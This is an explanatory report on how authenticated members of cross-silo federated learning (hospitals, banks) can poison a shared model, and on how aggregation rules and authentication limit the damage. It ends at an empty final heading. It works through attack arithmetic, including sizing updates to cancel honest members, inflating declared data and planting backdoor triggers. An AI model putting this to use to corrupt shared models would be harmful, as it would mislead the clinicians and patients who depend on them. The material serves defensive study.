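# Poisoning by authenticated participants in cross-silo federated learning: residual risk, auditing and unequal hardware

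## What is cross-silo federated learning, and how can a participant poison it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The server combines these changes and sends out the updated model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term in work at Google on models for mobile phones.

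In cross-silo federated learning, organisations such as hospitals or banks train a model together. Each organisation, called a silo, keeps its data and trains locally. The silos, the server and the rules they train under make up a federation. Hospitals have good reason to join one because a single hospital may see few cases of a rare disease, and confidentiality or the law may forbid it to share patient records.

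The server never sees the data, so it takes each silo's contribution largely on trust. Authentication proves which organisation sent a contribution, but not that the contribution was produced honestly. A malicious silo is an authenticated member that departs from the protocol or trains on corrupted data, either by choice or because an intruder has taken it over. Poisoning is the harm this does to the shared model.

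### One round of training

Suppose ten hospitals want a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Training proceeds in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps.

1. The server selects the participants. With ten hospitals it normally takes all of them.
2. The server sends them the current parameters and a training program.
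3. Each hospital runs the program on its own X-rays. The program shows the model a small batch of images, compares the answers with the radiologists' labels and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It works through the data batch by batch, often several times over. The difference between the parameters the hospital ends with and those it received is its update.
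4. The server combines the ten updates into one by means of a formula, the aggregation rule.
5. The server applies the combined update to the model, and the next round begins.

The standard aggregation rule is FedAvg, short for Federated Averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper. It is an average in which silos with more data count for more:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

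Here $w_{\text{old}}$ stands for the current parameters, $K$ for the number of silos, $\Delta_k$ for the update from silo $k$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples that silo declares, and $n$ for the total over all silos. The fraction $n_k/n$ is the silo's aggregation weight. The original paper averages the locally trained models instead of the updates, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one.

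If all ten hospitals declare 1,000 X-rays, each has a weight of 1,000/10,000, or 10%. Suppose nine honest hospitals each return a change of +0.10 to one parameter. If the tenth does the same, the parameter rises by 0.10. If the tenth instead returns −0.90, the combined change is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0, so it cancels the other nine hospitals' change. A 10% weight doesn't cap the damage, because FedAvg multiplies each update by its weight without limiting the update's size.

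Suppose the tenth hospital now declares 6,000 X-rays while the others still declare 1,000 each. Of the 15,000 total, the tenth hospital has a weight of 40% and the other nine have about 6.7% each. A change of −0.15 now cancels the other nine, since 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0. In general, to cancel honest silos that all send the same update, a silo with weight $p$ needs an opposite update $(1-p)/p$ times as large, which is nine times at a weight of 10% and one and a half times at 40%. An update one and a half times as large is much harder to notice, because the sizes of honest hospitals' updates can easily differ by half.

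The server cannot check the figure of 6,000 because it never sees the records, so a silo can gain weight by overstating its data. A large hospital may also reach 40% honestly, and anyone who breaks into it then gains that weight. Capping how much of a silo's data counts toward its weight would help with both problems. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) found such a cap highly effective against corrupted training data, though in simulations of large networks of phones. In a federation of hospitals, the cap would also reduce what the model learns from an honest large member.

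### Ten hospitals and ten million phones

McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg for phones, a setting called cross-device federated learning, and much of the research on poisoning still assumes this setting. The table gives typical differences between cross-device and cross-silo federated learning, drawn from Avent and colleagues and from Shejwalkar and colleagues.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
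|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 2 to 100 organisations | Thousands to billions of phones or other devices |
| Active in each round | Normally all | A small sample, often 50 to 5,000 |
| Identity | The server can address each member by name | The server does not track individual devices |
| Continuity | The same members return every round | Mostly new devices every round |
| Drop-outs | Rare | 5% or more of the sample |

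*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts the usual size of a cross-silo federation at dozens or hundreds of members, with a minimum of two, though these numbers are conventions rather than limits.

A single poisoner can influence the model far more in cross-silo learning than in cross-device learning. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 million phones for 1,000 rounds, picking 1,000 phones at random each round. About 90% of the phones never take part, and one that does will probably supply a thousandth of the average in a single round. If ten hospitals with equal data train a model together for 1,000 rounds, each supplies a tenth of the average in every round.

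Attacks that need several consecutive rounds show the same gap. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider a network in which the server draws 10% of the clients each round. The chance that it draws a particular client five times in a row is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. They conclude that many published attacks assume far more participation than a real attacker would get. That objection is fair for phones, but it fails in a cross-silo federation where everyone takes part in every round, because the probability is then one. A returning member also receives the new model each time, so it can see what its last update achieved and adjust the next.

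Avent and colleagues wrote that an adversary who controls a single client may be insignificant among devices but "could have enormous impact" among silos. Shejwalkar and colleagues rate the danger much lower. They report that corrupted training data had no effect in their cross-silo experiments, even with plain averaging, and they argue that direct tampering with updates is unlikely where contracts bind the members and professionals maintain the software. The argument about tampering concerns how often a silo turns malicious, and a silo that did so would still carry its 10% weight in the average.

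Current federations can have fewer than ten members. The Cancer AI Alliance joins four US cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Fred Hutch (2026) reported in March that the alliance was trying out its platform on eight pilot projects, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* reported that their data came from more than 1 million patients. One project aims to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit from early radiation. Researchers at Fred Hutch first settle on a model structure using their own data, then send the model to the other centres. Each centre trains it on roughly 70% of its de-identified records and returns the parameters, and a central location merges the results. The remaining 30% is used to test the model. Fred Hutch does not name the aggregation rule. If it were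 an equal average, each centre would have a weight of 25%, and one centre could cancel the other three by sending an update in the opposite direction at three times the normal size.

Banking is at an earlier stage. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran experiments on fraud with 13 financial institutions. In one experiment, participants used federated learning to train a model to detect anomalous transactions. It detected twice as many known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The experiment used ten million artificial transactions, and Swift planned a second phase with real ones.

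### What a malicious silo can do

Data poisoning means corrupting the training data while the training software runs as intended. In the X-ray federation, someone at the tenth hospital might relabel images of pneumonia as healthy, and the model would then learn from the false labels. Model poisoning means altering the update directly, which requires control of the training software.

Corrupted data also changes the update, so Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. They conjectured that direct tampering is the stronger attack but knew of no formal proof. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a simple reason to believe it. Training adjusts a parameter using a gradient, which measures how much the output changes when the parameter changes. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, the gradient is always 0 or 1, whatever X-rays are used, but someone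 who controls the software can set it to 7.

The attacker's aim is separate from the route. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, so all ten hospitals miss more cases of pneumonia. A total collapse would be obvious, but a modest loss might not be. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model that reaches 85% accuracy in honest training and between 78% and 82% under attack. The operator sees only the lower figure and may well assume it is the best the data allow.

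A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. For example, the trigger might be a small bright square in the corner of the image. The poisoned model reads ordinary X-rays as well as before, but labels any X-ray with the square as healthy. The backdoor can come from the tenth hospital's training images, if they carry the square and the false label, or from its software, if it returns an update that produces the same behaviour.

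The trigger can also be a natural feature of the image. Avent and colleagues describe a model that labels every green car as a bird, even when the picture is unaltered. The hospital equivalent would be a model that fails on images from one make of scanner. Many authors classify backdoors as "targeted" attacks. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this wider term for any attack that degrades one task and spares the rest.

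### Taking the median instead of the average

An obvious remedy is to replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which aims to limit the effect of a minority of bad updates. The median is one example, because it is less sensitive to extremes. Suppose the nine honest hospitals return 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14 for one parameter, and the tenth returns −0.90. The average is 0, while the median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values in order, is 0.095. If the tenth hospital sends −900 instead, the average falls to about −90 and the median stays at 0.095. If it sends +900, the median is 0.105. Whatever it sends, the median stays between 0.095 and 0.105. The coordinate-wise median applies this rule to every parameter in the model. In its plain form it also ignores how much data each silo declares, so overstating the amount has no effect on the result.

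The range is wider when the honest hospitals disagree more. If their values had run from −1 to +1, the tenth hospital could have moved the median much further. The median also discards information when nobody is attacking, because an honest hospital with unusual patients looks like an outlier. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a model trained across 1,000 simulated clients with differing data reached 86.6% accuracy with the average and 84.2% with the median.

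### Why honest updates differ

Data heterogeneity means the silos' data differ. A children's hospital and a veterans' hospital see different lungs and diseases, and one may have ten times as many images as the other. McMahan and colleagues included such uneven data in the original federated learning problem, and allowed that the error on one participant's data may be an arbitrarily poor estimate of the error on everyone's.

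Heterogeneous compute means that the silos' machines differ in processors, memory, speed, numerical precision or software. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* lists it separately from differences in data and says both occur in cross-silo and cross-device training. If two hospitals trained on identical X-rays in the same order, any difference between their updates would come from differences in compute.

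Processor speed alone can cause a large difference between hospitals' updates. A hospital adjusts its parameters once per batch, so the number of adjustments in a round is its number of images times the number of passes it makes over them, divided by the batch size. With 1,000 images in batches of 50, five passes give 100 adjustments. A hospital with an old processor that completes only two passes before the deadline makes 40, and will usually return a smaller update. Rounding adds small differences when processors work at different precision.

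The server receives only a list of numbers from each silo, so it cannot tell whether one list is far from the others because of an unusual patient population, a slow machine or a malicious silo. A strict rule against outlying lists will sometimes penalize the children's hospital, but relaxing it leaves room for an attacker.

### What the software does by default

Most federated learning platforms offer little protection against poisoning. Chen and colleagues compared 14 of them, from companies and universities. All 14 offer FedAvg, a plain average of participants' updates, and for five it is the only aggregation rule listed. Eleven list no security guarantee. The exceptions are IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower, which offer robust rules such as Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours. Six of the 14 are only research simulators, but of the eight that Chen and colleagues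 class as fit for real deployment, six list no guarantee.

Privacy is much better supported. All 14 offer at least one technique for it, such as differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual records, or secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. These techniques protect the silos' data but were not designed to protect the model from a silo.

The count covers the aggregation rules that the software offers, which may differ from what a federation runs. A hospital group on IBM FL can leave Krum switched off, and a group on a platform without robust rules can write its own. There is less evidence on actual use, but it is consistent with the count. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that averaging was the only rule used in practical applications, because it is efficient. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), Jimenez-Gutierrez,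 Falkouskaya and colleagues still call FedAvg the most widely used rule.

Chen and colleagues blame the slow adoption of defences on complexity, heavy computation and the need for extra infrastructure. Computation is a weak reason in a cross-silo federation, which has few members. The defence Krum, for example, compares every pair of updates, or about half a million pairs for 1,000 phones but only 45 for ten hospitals. A better reason to hesitate is that defences can discard what unusual but honest members contribute, which matters more when there are only ten members to learn from.

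## Who can still poison a federation whose members are all authenticated?

Authentication shows which member sent an update and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the member trained honestly. A harmful update can still come from a genuine member, or from anyone who controls its records, software or keys.

### From licence to signed update

A federation checks its members' identities with digital signatures. Each hospital generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it shares. It signs a file with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that this exact file was signed with the matching private key.

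A public key doesn't show who owns it, so somebody has to vouch for the owner. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, assign this to an issuer such as a licensing board or a health ministry. If the issuer accepts the hospital's licence and accreditation, it signs a credential that ties the hospital's key to an expiry date. Ghanta, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Verifiability in Federated Learning*, instead use X.509 certificates, the type that websites use to prove their identity.

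Credentials protect against a Sybil attack, in which one party joins under many false identities to gain influence. An attacker can generate a thousand key pairs in moments, but would have to deceive or corrupt the issuer to get a thousand credentials. The protection therefore depends on how well the issuer checks applicants. Credentials are also issued per institution rather than per owner, so a company with three licensed hospitals could honestly obtain three credentials and control three updates in every round.

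Admission determines what a credentialed member may do in a particular training run. Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026), in *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, argue that federations often scatter these permissions across cloud settings and improvised code, so the permissions drift and nobody can later reconstruct why a request was allowed. They propose a gateway in front of the server. Before training starts, each organisation's administrator issues signed tokens that list what the holder may do in that run, such as fetch the model or submit an update. Every request must carry the token and a fresh signature, made with the holder's private key, that covers the request and a time stamp, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The gateway allows or denies each request and records the decision with its reason.

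Fenoglio and Treleaven tested the gateway on a small federation training a model to recognise handwritten digits. The gateway admitted valid requests and refused those that attempted an operation missing from the member's token or carried a signature that was stale or from the wrong key. A full check took about 0.26 milliseconds, too little delay to justify skipping it. Fenoglio and Treleaven say their design does not attempt to defend against malicious updates.

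When a hospital submits an update, its software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the update changes. Ghanta and colleagues have the hospital sign this hash. Tertulino and colleagues have the hospital record it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member can rewrite, and the server uses only updates that match their recorded hashes. Both methods expose tampering between the hospital and the server, but not tampering before the update is hashed, because the software will hash whatever update it receives.

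Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary certificates would keep impostors out as well as the ledger does, with negligible overhead, if the members trust a single operator to check the certificates. The ledger also lets members confirm for themselves whom the federation admitted.

The last step is for the issuer to revoke a hospital's credential if the hospital discovers that someone has stolen its key. In Tertulino and colleagues' system, the ledger then rejects the hospital's further submissions, even within the same round, but a submission it has already accepted stays in that round's average. Revocation also leaves the effects of earlier rounds in the model, and it can begin only after somebody notices the theft. Fenoglio and Treleaven do not cover revocation in the middle of a run, but they suggest short-lived tokens and regular key changes to limit the exposure.

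Ghanta and colleagues argue that authentication should continue throughout training, because an attacker can compromise a member in any round. Their access tokens expire after a set number of rounds, and members renew them with a longer-lived token. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token, but it offers little protection against an intruder on a hospital's training computer, who can renew the token just as the hospital does.

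### A valid signature on false labels

Suppose the tenth hospital in the X-ray federation relabels its pneumonia images as healthy. Its licence is genuine, its token allows it to submit updates, its signature is valid and its hash matches. The server has no identity-based reason to refuse the update.

Some systems have members prove more than their identity, but these proofs do not rule out poisoning. *FedPoP* (2025) lets members prove that they took part in training, but assumes that they do not poison the model. Ghanta and colleagues ask each hospital to prove that it carried out a computation correctly, using a zero-knowledge proof that does not reveal its data. A hospital that trains correctly on false labels can still provide this proof. The threat model in *zkFL-Health* (2025), a design for medical federations, includes members who plant backdoors, and the paper notes that such proofs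 establish only that a computation was correct.

### The adversaries that remain

Five kinds of adversary can act through a genuine member. They differ in how much they control.

| Adversary | Controls | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest member | Its records, labels, training software, update, declared amount of data and keys | The server, the aggregation rule and other members' data |
| Employee of a member | Whatever the job gives access to, such as labels or the training program | Systems outside the job |
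| Intruder with a member's keys | Updates sent in the member's name | The member's records, unless the intruder has also entered its systems |
| Compromised supplier | The software or data it delivers, perhaps to several members | The members' keys |
| Patient or customer | Their own records | The model, the software, the keys and other people's records |

A dishonest member has the most freedom. *STAIN-FL* (2026) assumes such an attacker, who controls one agency in a federation that trains a model to spot unusual events in surveillance video. The attacker can change that agency's labels, training settings and update, but not the server or the aggregation rule.

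Some members may do harm without intending to. *PoCQ* (2026) describes free-riders in federations of competing institutions. To save effort, these members download the shared model and upload random or repeated parameters to look as if they had trained. Plain averaging then mixes these useless parameters into the model.

What an employee can corrupt depends on their job. A clerk who enters diagnosis codes can corrupt the training data without access to the training software, while an engineer who maintains that software can alter the update directly. Neither needs to steal a key if the hospital's system signs updates automatically. Employees of the organisation that runs the server could interfere with the aggregation. *PPFPL* (2025), a defence against data poisoning in cross-silo federations, explicitly excludes such employees from its threat model.

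An intruder who has copied only a hospital's private key can send updates from elsewhere but cannot alter the hospital's records. The hospital normally keeps sending its own updates, so the server may receive two for the same member. An intruder inside the training computer is harder to notice, because the harmful update arrives from the usual machine in place of the honest one. Specialised hardware can stop an intruder from copying a key, but a compromised training program could still use that hardware to sign a bad update.

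A compromised supplier, such as a company that labels X-rays or maintains the training program, may never appear in the federation's list of members. If six of a federation's ten hospitals use the same labelling company, an error or attack there affects six updates at once. All six hospitals may be honest, but each will still sign its own bad update.

Individual patients and customers have the least control. A bank customer can choose which transactions to make, and a patient can give false answers on a questionnaire. A fraud ring with hundreds of accounts can shape more of a bank's records, but it still cannot change the bank's model update directly.

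### Ten simulated hospitals, one or two of them malicious

Tertulino and colleagues measured how much protection an identity check provides. They used MIMIC-IV, a database of real patient records from one hospital system, to predict which patients would die in hospital. The data covered 546,028 adult admissions, of which 2.16% ended in death. The model used seven facts about each admission, including age, insurance and the number of recorded diagnoses. The counts of diagnoses and procedures are complete only at discharge, so the task was useful for testing security but not as a clinical tool.

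They divided the admissions among ten simulated hospitals and deliberately made the hospitals unequal. In one of the random divisions, the smallest had 8,653 admissions and the largest 105,576, about 19% of the total. The share of patients who died ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. All ten hospitals took part in every round.

The score was AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score well below 0.5 means that the model tends to assign higher risk to survivors than to patients who died.

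In the Sybil experiments, between 2 and 15 fake hospitals joined the ten genuine ones from round 10 of 50. When the fakes all sent the same random numbers, FedAvg's score fell to 0.826 with two fakes and to 0.568 with five. The coordinate-wise median still scored 0.892 with five fakes. With ten fakes, half of all participants, it scored 0.500, which is no better than guessing.

The identity gate then admitted only credentialed hospitals and combined their updates with FedAvg. The score was 0.873 at every level of attack up to 60% fakes, against 0.874 with no attack. Tertulino and colleagues point out that this follows from the design, because the gate rejects fakes whatever their updates contain, so their number makes no difference. The experiment shows that the software did what the design requires, refusing all 15,785 fake submissions made during training.

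The gate gave no protection once the attacker held a credential. In a separate experiment without fakes, the largest one or two hospitals inverted every label in their own training data from round 10, so that deaths became survivals and vice versa. Tertulino and colleagues repeated each condition three times with different random divisions of the data. The table gives the AUC after round 50.

| Rule behind the gate | One malicious hospital | Two malicious hospitals |
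|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, mean | 0.746 | 0.411 |
| FedAvg, individual runs | 0.886, 0.874, 0.480 | 0.810, 0.219, 0.204 |
| Median, mean | 0.894 | 0.893 |

The FedAvg means combine very different outcomes. With one malicious hospital, two runs produced good models and the third fell to 0.480, from 0.830 without the attack. The standard deviation was 0.231, so three runs are too few to estimate the average damage reliably, but they show that one credentialed hospital can sometimes ruin the model. With two malicious hospitals, two of the three runs produced a model that ranked patients largely in reverse.

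Each run divided the patients differently, so the largest hospital's weight and death rate changed. These differences may explain much of the spread, though Tertulino and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They deliberately chose the largest hospitals because FedAvg gives those the most weight.

The median's results were steady, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.001, but the attack was simple. The malicious hospitals flipped labels and otherwise trained normally. Tertulino and colleagues did not test insiders who collude, target particular patients or misreport how much data they hold. They also cite earlier work in which carefully designed updates defeated robust aggregation rules even when the attackers were a minority. The score of 0.894 therefore shows that the median withstands one or two label-flipping hospitals out of ten, but not how it would perform against a more skilled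 attacker.

The damage also depends on when the attack starts. In the runs without an attack, the model reached its best score within the first ten rounds and then slowly declined. The insiders began only at round 10, so a federation that saved its best early model, chosen on clean validation data, would probably have avoided most of the damage. If an insider flipped labels from the first round, there would be no clean model to return to.

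The median also relies on an honest majority, which a shared supplier could remove without any fake identities. In one of the Sybil experiments, ten fake hospitals trained on real records with inverted labels alongside ten honest ones, and the median's score fell to 0.186. If a labelling company inverted the labels at half the genuine hospitals, the identity gate would admit them all and the median would receive a similar mix of updates, so its score might fall in a similar way.

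### The case that malicious silos are unlikely

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning across silos is impractical. An attacker who wants to alter updates must break into the training system completely and stay there, because this type of attack repeats every round. In a cross-silo federation, the target would be a large organisation such as a bank, with professionally maintained software and a contract with the other members. A plausible attack would need a strong incentive, such as money, and either several members willing to break their contracts together or one willing to hack another and risk criminal prosecution.

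They anticipate the objection that large organisations are often broken into. They reply that large data breaches are short-lived and that the intruders can only steal information, not change the infrastructure.

*Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, also calls poisoning less serious across silos because attackers are less likely to compromise an organisation than a phone or other small device. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) treats model poisoning as possible only in cross-device learning, on the ground that silos are trusted organisations under contract.

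Contracts are best at deterring deliberate poisoning by a member's management. A hospital that damages a shared diagnostic model risks its reputation, its partnerships and a lawsuit, and it also gets a worse model. Contracts are less likely to deter a resentful employee, and they do not deter an outside intruder. They also work only if the other members can detect the poisoning and trace it to its source.

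Poisoning a federation does not always require several conspirators. A single malicious hospital caused Tertulino and colleagues' third run to fail, without breaking into another member. It changed only its labels, not its training software, so an argument against model poisoning does not cover this attack.

The comparison with data breaches is also weak. The three examples that Shejwalkar and colleagues cite are news reports about collections of stolen passwords. Such reports reveal little about how long intruders can remain in a hospital's or bank's systems, and a stolen password may be what lets an intruder in. Ransomware also shows that intruders do more than steal, because it encrypts the victim's files. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention ransomware when they discuss phones, as something an attacker with a network of hacked devices might prefer to poisoning.

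An intruder inside a bank can usually make money faster by stealing funds or demanding a ransom than by degrading a fraud model, so an intruder who wants money has less reason to poison the model. This argument is weaker for someone who wants a particular fraud to pass unnoticed, or who cares about damage more than money.

An intruder also needs access only while training lasts. Local training of Tertulino and colleagues' small model took each hospital about five seconds per round, or little more than three minutes of computing over the 40 rounds under attack. Training will take far longer with larger models and in real organisations, perhaps days or weeks. The period is still limited, though, and every member may know it from the federation's timetable.

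### The experiment with fifty silos

Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that data poisoning can happen across silos, and they tested it by simulating 50 silos that each collected data from the same number of users, such as patients or bank customers. An attacker controlled some of the users, who supplied mislabelled data and each contributed 100 times as much data as an average user. The attacker's users were spread evenly over the silos in one version and concentrated in a few silos in the other.

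In *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, Shejwalkar (2023) plots results for silos that learned to recognise handwritten characters or small photographs while attackers controlled from 0.01% to 10% of users. Accuracy fell negligibly on both tasks, with plain averaging and with three robust rules. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that honest silos outnumber the poisoned ones when the attacker's users are concentrated, and that honest users outnumber the attacker's inside each silo when they are spread out.

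With 50 equal silos, each silo serves 2% of all users, so an attacker with 1% of users can fill half of one silo, and one with 10% can fill five. Five silos out of 50 is the same proportion as one hospital out of ten, so the 10% case is relevant to a federation of ten equal members. In a federation of four equal members, each member is 25% of the total, which is above the 10% maximum. The largest of the unequal hospitals of Tertulino and colleagues is also above it, with about 19% of admissions in one division.

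If five poisoned silos each hold 100 times the normal amount of data, they have 500 units between them, against 45 units in the other 45 silos. FedAvg's usual weighting by data size would give those five about 92% of the weight in the average. A result of almost no damage therefore suggests that the experiment weighted silos equally or nearly equally. Real federations that weight by declared data would not have that protection.

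Equal weights cannot explain the result for evenly spread users. At 10%, those users would supply about 92% of the records in every silo, so the model would learn mostly from their records even though most users would be honest. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not address this, so their explanation is convincing only for the smaller attacks.

The experiment also tested only untargeted poisoning, which it measured by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. It did not test backdoors, which can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. The silos were honest and trained normally on whatever data their users supplied. The finding that data poisoning has no effect across silos therefore applies best to large federations of equal members whose users supply a little bad data. Tertulino and colleagues' failed run, by contrast, had ten unequal members, one of which falsified all its labels.

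### Who would have a reason?

Rivalry gives some members a motive to poison the shared model. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe federated learning as a way for "mutually untrusted clients" to work together, and give competing banks as an example. They add that a malicious company could gain an advantage by slightly lowering the accuracy of its competitors' services. A bank that poisoned a shared fraud model could keep a better model trained on its own records, but its gain would be limited because it would give up what it could have learned from the others.

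A rival might instead want the federation to fail. Chen and colleagues note that members may lose confidence and withdraw if an attack disrupts the shared model. A member that plants a backdoor can keep using an accurate model while the errors it chose affect others, so it loses less than it would from a general drop in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also object that many published attacks assume control of 20% to 50% of participants, which would be very costly among millions of phones. In a federation of four organisations, however, a single member makes up 25% of the participants.

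Recent security work often assumes that some silos are malicious. *STAIN-FL* considers one compromised agency. *PPFPL* allows for fewer than half of the members to be malicious, on the ground that large organisations' high reputation makes a malicious majority unrealistic. Shejwalkar's dissertation repeats the argument that model poisoning across silos is impractical, but a later chapter sets up a test of a cross-silo federation in which one malicious member tries to plant a backdoor. These assumptions show which dangers researchers think are worth studying, but give no estimate of how often such attacks happen.

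Records of real attacks would be better evidence, but neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Tertulino and colleagues cite a case of poisoning in a working federation. Attacks may be rare, or victims may fail to recognise them, since a modest loss of accuracy is easy to miss. An organisation that does discover an attack may also prefer not to publicise it.

A larger federation is more likely to contain a malicious member, but that member usually has less influence on the average. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 1% chance of containing a malicious employee or intruder during a training run, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of $K$ members is compromised is then $1 - 0.99^K$, or about 4% for four members, 10% for ten and 39% for fifty. With equal weights, one compromised member would control 25%, 10% or 2% of the average, respectively. A supplier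 that serves many members would make simultaneous compromises more likely than if the chances were independent, and could give one attacker the combined weight of several members.

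## How far can one or two silos lower the model's accuracy?

If the server simply averages the updates, one silo can reduce the model to guessing, because nothing limits the size of the update it sends. Robust aggregation rules limit the damage, but they work less well when a larger share of the silos is malicious or when the honest updates differ more, so a small federation of dissimilar hospitals is the hardest to protect.

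### The pull of a single update

Under FedAvg, a silo with aggregation weight $p$ that sends the update $\Delta$ moves the model by $p\Delta$. The size of an update is its norm, $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If ten silos have equal weight, $p = 0.1$, so an update of norm 50 moves the model by 5 and an update of norm 5,000 moves it by 500.

Norm bounding puts a ceiling on this. The server chooses a threshold $\tau$ and shrinks any longer update to that length without changing its direction:

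$$\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\Delta_k\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\right)$$

A silo can now move the model by at most $p\tau$ per round. With ten equal silos and a threshold of 1, the maximum is 0.1 for one malicious silo and 0.2 for two that push in the same direction. A silo with 40% of the weight can still move the model by up to 0.4, so the federation also needs a limit on weights.

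The same 0.1 shift does more harm late in training. Suppose nine honest hospitals each send an update of norm 1. Early on, their updates point in much the same direction and together move the model by almost 0.9. A malicious hospital can undo 0.1 of that, which only slows training. Near the end, the honest updates mostly cancel, because a change that helps one hospital's patients hurts another's. If together they move the model by only 0.1, the malicious hospital can cancel that movement, and the model stops improving before it reaches its best accuracy.

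Norm bounding needs no estimate of how many silos are malicious, but it needs a good threshold. If honest updates have a norm of about 0.5, a threshold of 1 gives the malicious silo twice the influence of an honest one. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 removes that advantage. Lowering it further to 0.1 shrinks every update equally, so the malicious silo keeps the same share of the influence and training slows to a fifth of its speed.

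### Comparing the updates with one another

Other rules look for updates that disagree with the rest. For parameter $j$, the coordinate-wise median is

$$\Delta_j = \operatorname{median}(\Delta_{1j},\dots,\Delta_{Kj})$$

It assumes that more than half of the silos are honest.

The trimmed mean drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With the values sorted from lowest to highest, it is

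$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{K-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{K-f}\Delta_{(i)j}$$

This rule also requires an honest majority, and the server has to choose $f$ in advance. If the server allows for one malicious silo in ten and two of them send −900, one of those values remains after trimming. When the eight honest silos send about 0.1, the result is about −112.

Krum judges whole updates instead of single parameters. It gives each silo a score, the sum of the squared distances from its update to the $K-f-2$ nearest others:

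$$s(k) = \sum_{i \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_i \rVert^2$$

Here $N_k$ is the set of those nearest neighbours. With ten silos and $f=1$, each score covers seven neighbours. The server uses only the update with the lowest score. The Multi-Krum variant averages several low-scoring updates, so it uses more of what the honest silos have learned. Krum relies on the assumption that honest updates form a cluster and that one member can represent them all.

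### Federations of four and six

Krum's guarantee requires at least $2f+3$ silos to withstand $f$ malicious ones, which means five silos for one malicious silo and seven for two. Malicious silos can send identical updates, so each malicious update may have $f-1$ others at distance zero. With $2f+3$ silos, Krum scores each update by its distances to its $f+1$ nearest neighbours, so at least two of a malicious update's neighbours must come from honest silos.

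A federation of four, like the Cancer AI Alliance, therefore gets no guarantee from Krum against even one malicious member. Each update's score would depend only on its nearest neighbour, so Krum would choose one of the two most similar updates, even if they were alike only by chance. The guarantee covers a federation of six against one malicious member but not two.

These minimums may be too optimistic. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out a mistake in the original analysis of Krum, which overlooked that the choice of silo depends on the updates. Their own proof, for Krum with a preliminary averaging step, holds when fewer than a quarter of the silos are malicious. By that standard, a federation needs at least five silos to withstand one malicious silo and nine to withstand two.

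The median and the trimmed mean still work when one of four silos is malicious. With four silos they are the same rule, since both average the two middle values. If two are malicious, no rule can help, because the server cannot distinguish the honest half from the malicious half.

### How close the rules come to the honest average

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) compare the rules by their robustness coefficient $\kappa$. A rule has coefficient $\kappa$ if the squared distance between its result and the average of the honest updates is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. They prove that no rule can have a coefficient below $f/(K-2f)$. The table applies their formulas to small federations.

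| | 1 malicious of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Krum | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.27 | 1.78 | 1.56 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so the table is only a rough guide. With four silos, one of them malicious, they give 0.75 for the trimmed mean and 2.25 for the median, although the two rules are identical at that size. The dependence on variance is more informative. If all honest hospitals sent the same update, each of these rules would recover it exactly. The more the honest hospitals' updates differ, the further a malicious hospital can pull the result.

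### An error that no rule can remove

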